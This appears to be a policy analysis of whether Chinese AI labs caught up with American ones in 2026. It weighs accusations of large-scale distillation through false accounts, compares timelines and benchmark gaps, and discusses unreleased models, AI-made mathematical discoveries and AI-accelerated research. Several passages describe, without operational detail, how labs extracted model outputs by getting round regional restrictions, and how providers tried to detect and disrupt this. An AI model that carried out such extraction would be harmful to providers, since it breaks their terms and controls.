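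The fullest accusation came in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

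The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. That inference is weak, because a company may go to great trouble to get something that improves its model only a little, particularly if it costs far less than the alternative.

Some details of the agencies' account are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used the later models for versions such as V3.2, released in December 2025, but they can't explain the original R1, which came closer to the American frontier than any Chinese model since. The list for Moonshot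 includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run without an account.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure covers only V3's final training run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, priced at 2 dollars each. It excludes experiments, salaries and all data, so it doesn't measure the full cost of developing the model.

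### Replies from China and the accusers' interests

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In April its embassy in Washington called them baseless, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. In September the foreign ministry called them "groundless" and credited China's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance", Osmonbekov reported.

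Chinese officials responded differently in private when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with regulators in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. A US official said they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That position is consistent with Chinese labs having done most of what Anthropic describes.

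Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate and widely used method. The dispute is mainly about permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without its consent. A Chinese lab that uses Claude through a false account also breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions, whether or not it trains on the answers. These breaches matter for deciding what Washington should do, but not for estimating how much Chinese labs could have achieved alone, because training on 10,000 answers improves a model by the same amount whether its developer bought them openly or got them by deception.

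Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter export controls on chips. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because Chinese progress that depends on American models is not evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The accusation could hurt that sale as well as help it, because investors may wonder what Anthropic's lead is worth if a competitor can copy it through false accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) raised this question in June in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

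### What Chinese documents show

In an investigation published in November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents are valuable because the people who did the distilling wrote many of them. They describe researchers who use American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe companies that sell software to automate the process and specialists who prepare the material for training smaller Chinese models.

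In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. This gave them 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, to teach a smaller model to organise such work.

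An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation makes economic sense because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and can reuse it many times. Beijing also encourages distillation. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing that includes support for it. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a factory can just as well use a small model distilled from a Chinese one.

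The reviews show that distillation from American models is common and that Chinese researchers discuss it openly. They contain much less evidence about flagship models. The training set built from o1's answers is about 300 times smaller than the set of exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, and the models trained in these examples are existing or smaller ones, not the next Kimi or DeepSeek model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for the teacher model's maker to produce the next breakthrough.

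### The volume in proportion

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers measure training data in tokens, so any comparison needs an average length. If an exchange averages 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, then Moonshot's total is:

3.4 million × 5,000 = 17 billion tokens

That is about 0.05% of the 35 trillion tokens Meituan used to pre-train LongCat 2.0. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to 0.75 billion tokens, MiniMax's to 65 billion and Alibaba's to 144 billion. Even Alibaba's would be only 0.4% of that corpus. A model can't have got most of its general knowledge from so little text.

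For post-training, however, 17 billion tokens is a lot. Among well-known public datasets, Tülu 3 (for general post-training, 2024) has about 500 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3 (for teaching reasoning, 2025) has about ten billion, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Moonshot's exchanges would be about 34 times the size of Tülu 3 and 1.7 times the size of OpenThoughts 3.

The assumed length is uncertain. Among the same public sets, Tülu 3 averages about 500 tokens per prompt and OpenThoughts 3 about 8,300, which would put Moonshot's total anywhere from 1.7 to 28 billion tokens. Agent work complicates the count because each request usually repeats the whole conversation so far. If a programming task takes 50 requests, 3.4 million exchanges record only 68,000 tasks. That is fewer than the 100,000 records *OpenThoughts-Agent* used to raise Qwen3-32B's average agent score by 22 points.

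Token counts are also a poor measure of the value of grading. A grade can be a single number, but the developer can use it to decide which of the student model's attempts to reward. If DeepSeek used all its 150,000 exchanges to grade groups of 16 attempts, one attempt per exchange, it could cover about 9,400 tasks. That would be a useful amount of reinforcement learning on work that a program can't check, with fewer than one-twentieth as many exchanges as Moonshot had.

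The volumes are large enough to have noticeably improved the accused labs' models, especially at agent work, where a few good examples can get reinforcement learning started. To find out whether they did, researchers have to look at how the models developed.

### Timing

If distillation drove Chinese progress, Chinese models should have gained on American ones when distillation was most intense. On Epoch AI's capability index, as SCSP read it from a chart, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025. Most of that period came before the distillation campaigns, which the agencies date from "at least late 2024". By November 2025 the lead had grown to about nine points, although DeepSeek, Moonshot and others were supposedly distilling on a large scale by then.

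Alibaba's results in the summer of 2026 fit the theory better. Its campaign ended in early June, and Qwen3.8-Max, which it previewed in July, came within a point of K3 on Epoch AI's index. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro gained six points between April and August and finished only about a point below Qwen, even though Anthropic counted less than 1% as many exchanges for DeepSeek as for Alibaba. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot and has not produced the leading Chinese model. The number of exchanges is therefore a bad predictor of which lab did well, though four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Anthropic's counts cover different periods and only its own models.

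Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Freifeld reports that three days after Fable's launch, the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to disable it worldwide. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and post-training comes after it, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of K3's training.

The accusation is still plausible. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, three days would yield 1.9 million exchanges, or almost ten billion tokens on the earlier assumption. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model shows that a lab can react within a day. Fable's answers could have improved K3's agent skills shortly before release, but they can't account for its design, its pre-training or most of its knowledge. Older Claude and GPT models could have contributed earlier, and the agencies say they did.

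The main weakness of all such arguments is that Chinese labs also rented and smuggled more chips, raised more money and improved their methods over the same months. SCSP's report says of its own chart, "Convergence does not establish causation." Likewise, Chinese models fell further behind during 2025, but this doesn't show that distillation had no effect, because they might have fallen even further without it.

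### Uneven skills

A distilled model should be weaker at tasks its teacher refuses than at tasks its teacher answers freely. The Decoder explains K3's poor hacking results this way, saying that Anthropic's filters kept hacking material out of any Claude answers Moonshot used. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills in those models that a customer could hardly have copied.

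Later results count against this as the main explanation. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released three months after K3, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the UK government's simulated company networks. Moonshot could hardly have got those skills from filtered answers. DeepSeek's V4-Flash doubled its score on CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, between April and July. Reinforcement learning works well for hacking, so K3 may have been weak at hacking simply because Moonshot had not yet put much effort into it. But the UK testers did not repeat ExploitBench, where K3 had trailed most, so the weakness The Decoder predicts may still exist.

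Chinese models come closest to American ones at coding and other agent tasks, and scaling01 suspects that distillation helped most there. But these are also the skills that reinforcement learning improves most, so it's hard to tell from this pattern how much distillation contributed. A lab that used Claude's answers and a lab that built its own training tasks would both end up with a model that is strong at coding and weaker at unfamiliar research problems.

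A model that calls itself Claude would be more direct evidence of copying, but it would prove little about how much was copied. The internet is full of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote, so a model can pick up their names and habits in pre-training without anyone deliberately distilling them.

### Subtracting what Chinese labs did themselves

Another approach is to work out how much Chinese labs achieved through their own methods and attribute the rest to distillation. Customers can't learn how Claude's attention or chips work from its answers, so Kimi Delta Attention and DeepSeek's compressed attention can't come from distillation. Neither can most of the 2.5-fold gain in pre-training efficiency that Moonshot reports for K3, because that figure measures how well the model predicts text before post-training.

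By the earlier rough calculation, Moonshot got five to six times as much out of its compute as the leading American lab had at the same level. Distillation is only one of several possible reasons, so that figure doesn't show how much it contributed. If Moonshot trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, as the White House says, its compute may be well above a tenth of the leading lab's. In that case its efficiency advantage would be smaller, and distillation would have less to explain.

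The effects of distillation are hardest to separate from those of a lab's own work in post-training. The July jump in V4-Flash's agent scores could have come from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, from a good set of examples from Claude, or from both in sequence.

The teacher model may not have been American. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that open-weight models are now good enough to teach other models, so a lab no longer needs paid access to Claude or GPT. This weakens the claim that open models are merely copies of those two. DeepSeek could learn from Kimi, and Moonshot from GLM. But if Kimi had previously learned from Claude, DeepSeek could still acquire some of Claude's skills without using false accounts, and counting its exchanges with Claude would not reveal this.

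Insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs catch up. A US official who knew of the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Training K3 twice, once with answers from American models and once without, would isolate the effect. Only Moonshot could do that, and it has little reason to use its chips on it.

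### The crackdown of 2026

Washington has few legal tools against distillation itself. Export controls cover chips, and Osmonbekov noted in June that they did not cover the unauthorised collection of a model's answers. The Commerce Department also held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, although a committee of several agencies had judged the company a security risk.

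The government has therefore relied on pressure and on the companies' own defences. In April the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent a separate message to Beijing. In September NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to watch for accounts with far higher usage than a normal customer's, share what they find, and subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers may not achieve much, since reinforcement learning largely undid the effect in experiments by Javaheri and colleagues.

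Detection alone did not stop distillation either. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February, but it says Alibaba began the largest campaign so far two months later.

If distillation was the main source of Chinese progress and the crackdown worked, the gap should have widened since September. The results so far are mixed. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed American models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot. The UK's testers found that the lag in hacking had stayed roughly the same. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, K3.1 Pro trailed the best American model by 12 points in late October and by 19 in November. Ahmed also reported forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

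It is too early to learn much about distillation from this. K3.1 Pro came out six weeks after the agencies' warning, so Moonshot may have collected most of its training data before the warning, and a lab keeps the answers it has already gathered. Nobody outside the companies knows how much access the new defences cut off. The rule on renting chips abroad also began to have an effect in November, so if the gap grows in 2027, observers won't be able to tell whether the cause is lost access to answers or to chips.

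### What would happen if American labs slowed down or cut off access

The present gap is a poor guide to what would happen if American labs changed their behaviour. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make this point about "pacing", the proposal that American labs deliberately slow down to leave more time for safety work. A policymaker considering this wants to know how large the gap would be during a slowdown. If Chinese labs advance mostly on their own, they would soon catch up with the American labs and overtake them. If their progress depends on American progress, they would slow down too.

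tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage and returning researchers, and the help that American models give Chinese staff with their daily work. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and is comparatively easy to fix.

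A rough calculation shows how much depends on the unknown share. By scaling01's estimate Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the American frontier gains about 14. When K3 came out, it was 5.2 points below Fable 5. Suppose that a share s of Moonshot's progress comes from distillation and disappears when access ends. Moonshot's pace is then 13.8 × (1 − s), which gives these results:

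| Share of progress from distillation | Time to reach Fable 5 without access | Growth of the lag per year if American labs keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 months | almost none |
| 10% | 5 months | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 6 months |

The middle column also applies if American labs pause completely at the level of Fable 5. Even if half of Moonshot's progress came from distillation, ending access would delay it by only about four and a half months. The effect would matter more if American progress continued for several years, because a lab moving at half its former pace would fall about half a year further behind each year.

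The real effect would be less even. Distillation helps less as the student gets close to the teacher, so if access stayed open during a pause, Chinese labs might catch up quickly and then continue at their homegrown pace. Cutting off access would also take away Claude as a programming assistant, which the table leaves out. But Chinese labs could replace some of the lost answers with those of open-weight models, so distillation may be harder to stop than tilmanr and Schaeffer suppose.

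*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, puts less weight on the lag in months. It argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which will increasingly turn into speed as AI systems do more of the research. On this view, the United States could then slow down without losing much and speed up again if it had to. Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong, including that China might pool its chips in a single project, export controls might fail, or American labs might lose their lead by accident. The ninefold ratio matches the earlier count only if China's total leaves out the chips it rents abroad. With those included, the ratio is five or six to one, so a slowdown would be safest if Washington had first cut off China's access to rented chips, and success in doing that would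 matter more than distillation.

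## Unreleased models, first discoveries and what insiders say

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anyone who compared Chinese and American models in March therefore left out what was probably the most capable American one. Every lag calculated from release dates has this weakness, and how much it matters depends on whether American labs hold models back longer than Chinese ones.

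### How long American labs hold models back

If each lab finishes a model some time before releasing it, then:

lag between labs = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If American and Chinese labs hold their models back for the same length of time before release, the delays don't affect the measured gap between them. Kimi K3 came out about five months behind the American trend. If the American models it matched had been held back for six weeks, as Mythos Preview was, and Moonshot had released K3 immediately, the lag between the labs would have been about six and a half months.

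The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ordinary customers got a model of similar general ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. A restricted model isn't always stronger than the one on sale. According to Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model.

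OpenAI has repeatedly published results from models that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a February test of an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. The model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. By 1 August an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI released Astra at least five weeks later, in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

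Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. scaling01 suspected at the time that K3 seemed to have caught up only because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, unsure whether they could legally release models that might help with hacking or weapons. He also thought that more thorough safety testing added about a month to the American delay. He was right that OpenAI had a stronger model, or would have one within two weeks, but OpenAI's dates don't confirm that legal doubts were the reason for holding it back.

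### Unreleased Chinese models

Outsiders know much less about the models Chinese labs haven't released. In July 2026 RedNote, the company behind the social app Xiaohongshu, reported a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad for a model that was still in beta. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) also reports that the model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family with two larger versions, jazz and aria. RedNote isn't usually considered a candidate for a Chinese frontier lab, so a search for unreleased models that covers only the best-known developers could miss some.

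Liu (2026) reports in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* that DeepSeek announced on 31 July that the official version of V4-Pro was coming soon. The model came out 13 days later. Moonshot used an early version of K3 for its own engineering before the launch. Chinese labs therefore also have models before they release them, but the known delays are short. These cases are not evidence of a secret Chinese model far ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although a company that kept such a model entirely to itself would leave little trace of it.

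### Who reached new results first

Mathematics is a good field for judging who made a discovery first, because publication dates are on record and a computer can check many of the proofs. The table lists some of the most important AI results of 2026 and the main Chinese firsts.

| Date | Result | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
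| July | First perfect AI score at the Mathematical Olympiad | RedNote |
| By 1 August | New results on ten open problems | OpenAI |
| September | Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Full or partial solutions to 372 open problems | OpenAI |
| October | Proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| 26 October | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI |
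| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |
| 20 November | Stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Anthropic |
| 23 November | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |

The unit distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, which nine mathematicians examined. The Yang–Mills proof establishes that the theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically sound in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that both companies released versions a computer can check.

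The Riemann hypothesis, about the pattern of the prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

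China's most important first is a proof of the three-dimensional case of the Ghys conjecture. The French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed in 1995 that certain chaotic systems on complex-number spaces are all equivalent to simple algebraic ones. Xu Disheng of Great Bay University and his colleagues proved the three-dimensional case with Intern-S2, a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. 朱 (2026) describes their method in *我科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题*. The model first produced a 400-page report. The mathematicians picked out the promising parts and had the model develop them, repeating this over seven rounds until its map of linked sub-problems had grown from 15 to 389. Teams at Peking University then translated the four main theorems into 550,000 lines of Lean in about five days, using up to 100 AI agents at once.

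The real-number version of the conjecture is still open, according to *中国科研团队依托国产大模型 攻克三维Ghys猜想世界级数学难题* (盛, 2026). The Ghys proof also depended more on human guidance than OpenAI's October results did. One member of Xu's team had worked on the problem since his doctorate, whereas almost all of OpenAI's 372 results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Human guidance makes the Ghys proof weaker evidence of what Intern-S2 can do alone, but doesn't disqualify it, since Alpöge also worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

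RedNote's Olympiad score was also a first. The best AI systems of 2025, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had scored 35 points out of 42. But Olympiad problems have known solutions that a strong teenager can find in a few hours, and OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture two months earlier.

No result in the table comes from Google or xAI, although Axios mentions that Google has reported advances in mathematics. By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of all other American and Chinese developers. A Chinese developer could therefore match xAI, and perhaps Google, without making discoveries like those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

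### A direct comparison on research problems

Lists of discoveries are hard to compare because labs chose different problems, but the TCSExam test, published in November 2026, gave nine models the same 100 research tasks in theoretical computer science. Its five authors, who include Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, work at Moonshot, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, according to 字母榜's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026). An American model won, and there is little reason to doubt that result because Moonshot would have liked its own model to win.

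GPT-6 Astra wrote complete proofs for 14 of 20 theorems from recent papers (70%), and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 38.3%, according to 范 (2026) in *9个前沿大模型，如何证明人类数学极限？*. Weaker models proved more theorems when the researchers also supplied the idea of the proof and intermediate steps. K3 went from three to seven, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from none to six.

Chinese models did better at constructing mathematical objects. K3 built a network of 124 points with no triangles or four-sided loops. It has 630 lines, one more than the record the researchers cite. K3 also improved a quantum error-correcting code. These results are small but new, and they come from a model that anyone can download, though the researchers want independent checks of such records.

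The test also included 30 open conjectures, and no model solved one by itself. Graders accepted six submissions, but in each one the model found one of two counterexamples that OpenAI had already published, then rewrote it in Lean. The other 28 conjectures remained unsolved.

That result doesn't show that the nine models are worse at open problems than the one OpenAI used in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 on which it reported results, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. A model with a 6% chance of solving each of 28 conjectures would solve none of them about 18% of the time.

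### Compute, selection and publicity

Money might partly explain why American labs got these results first, though the attempts were often cheap. OpenAI estimates that the tokens used to find its ten summer results cost roughly 2,000 dollars in total. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each result, which would still be modest. For the October results, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate 100 to 1,000 dollars per successful attempt. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between 0.4 and 4 million dollars, or about 1,100 to 11,000 dollars per result with failures included. Moonshot, which raised 2 billion dollars in May, could afford that.

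Harder problems can cost far more. OpenAI spent millions on Navier–Stokes, according to Williams' newsletter, Understanding AI. Training a model that can solve such problems is the largest expense, and the American lead in compute matters a great deal there. Compute therefore probably explains part of the difference in discoveries, but a Chinese lab can't claim to be at the frontier on that basis, because a frontier lab needs enough compute to stay there.

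Labs also choose which successes to announce. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had tried without success before publishing its ten results. Some announcements have been wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed a model had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. OpenAI also withdrew one of its six First Proof claims. Within days of the October 2026 release, it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

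Corrections of this kind don't change the overall picture, because computers can check the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. A comparable Chinese discovery probably wouldn't have gone unnoticed for lack of publicity. State media covered the Ghys proof prominently, and Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026) called it the first time a domestic model had solved a world-class mathematical problem. By that account, no Chinese model had done so before October, five months after the unit distance result.

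The leaders reveal little about how their models make these discoveries. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October proofs. AI companies usually justify this secrecy as protection against distillation, according to Xinhua's *أكاديميون صينيون* (2026). Deng Yu, a Chinese winner of the Fields Medal, wants companies that announce major results to publish the model's reasoning. As a compromise, Wang Shiting of Renmin University suggests that companies publish the main steps and give independent researchers controlled access to the full records. Without such access, a Chinese lab can study the finished proof but not the training or the failed attempts that led to it.

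### Is AI speeding up the leading labs?

An unreleased model can help its developer build the next one. If that help already makes research much faster, the labs with the best internal models could widen their lead.

Mythos Preview had improved faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, but in April 2026 the company attributed the gain to causes other than AI-accelerated research. According to passages quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, it interviewed the people responsible, who had made their advances without significant help from AI. Employees' claims that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions in its first weeks also did not hold up. Anthropic's threshold for concern was two years of progress compressed into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

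The evidence from the autumn is mixed on whether AI is speeding up AI development. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

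OpenAI's data suggest a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR examined how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code, which the models had not seen. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This shows that pre-training improved faster, but the cause could be more compute or better human ideas rather than AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The forecast relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

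A speed-up limited to American labs would lengthen the forward-looking gap more than the backward-looking one. Suppose American models start 5.2 points ahead on Epoch AI's capability index, as Fable 5 was ahead of K3, and Chinese models keep gaining 14 points a year. After one year, the gaps would be:

| American gain per year | American lead | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
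| 14 points | 5.2 points | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 21 points | 12.2 points | 7 months | 10.5 months |
| 28 points | 19.2 points | 8 months | 16.5 months |

If the pace of American progress doubled, the usual "months behind" figure would rise only from 4.5 to eight, because it measures how long the faster American labs took to cover the gap. Chinese labs, still progressing at their old pace, would need over 16 months to cover it.

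The calculation assumes that Chinese labs get no speed-up of their own. They would probably get some once their models reached the level at which American models became useful researchers, and openly sold American models might help them sooner. But they would have fewer chips to run AI researchers and test their ideas. If American labs held back their best models, competitors would also have to wait longer for help from them.

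### What insiders have predicted

At AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, the moderator of a discussion among several leading Chinese researchers asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In the transcript published in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), only Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave a number. He said 20%, and called that "already very optimistic", but eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that the speakers put the chance below 20%.

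Lin's main reason was that OpenAI and others put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while serving customers took up most of his team's compute. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, thought the chance was "actually quite high", provided China solved its chip-making problems and built a stronger market for business software. He also said Chinese researchers quickly master an approach once someone has proved it works, but prefer safe problems to ones that might lead nowhere.

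Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), warned that the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. His company had just gone public, which gave him a reason to sound confident, so his warning is more credible. But he also wanted the government to give researchers more room for risky work, and a widening gap strengthens that case. For released models, the gap did widen until K3 reversed the trend in July.

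In April, DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning trailed by three to six months, a smaller gap than outside estimates gave for the model as a whole. But its estimate covered only reasoning, and DeepSeek had a product to promote. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was less upbeat with investors in May, when he reportedly said the biggest gap with the United States was in computing resources.

American lab leaders have a mixed record as well. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not expected a Chinese model as close as K3 for at least another six months, and he was wrong by tests of everyday usefulness. His company could argue for tighter chip controls whether the Chinese lag is long or short. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked in January whether Chinese labs could innovate beyond the frontier. The year's mathematics mostly supports his doubt, though the Ghys proof is the clearest exception. The forecasts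 by Lin and Yao can't be tested until at least January 2029.
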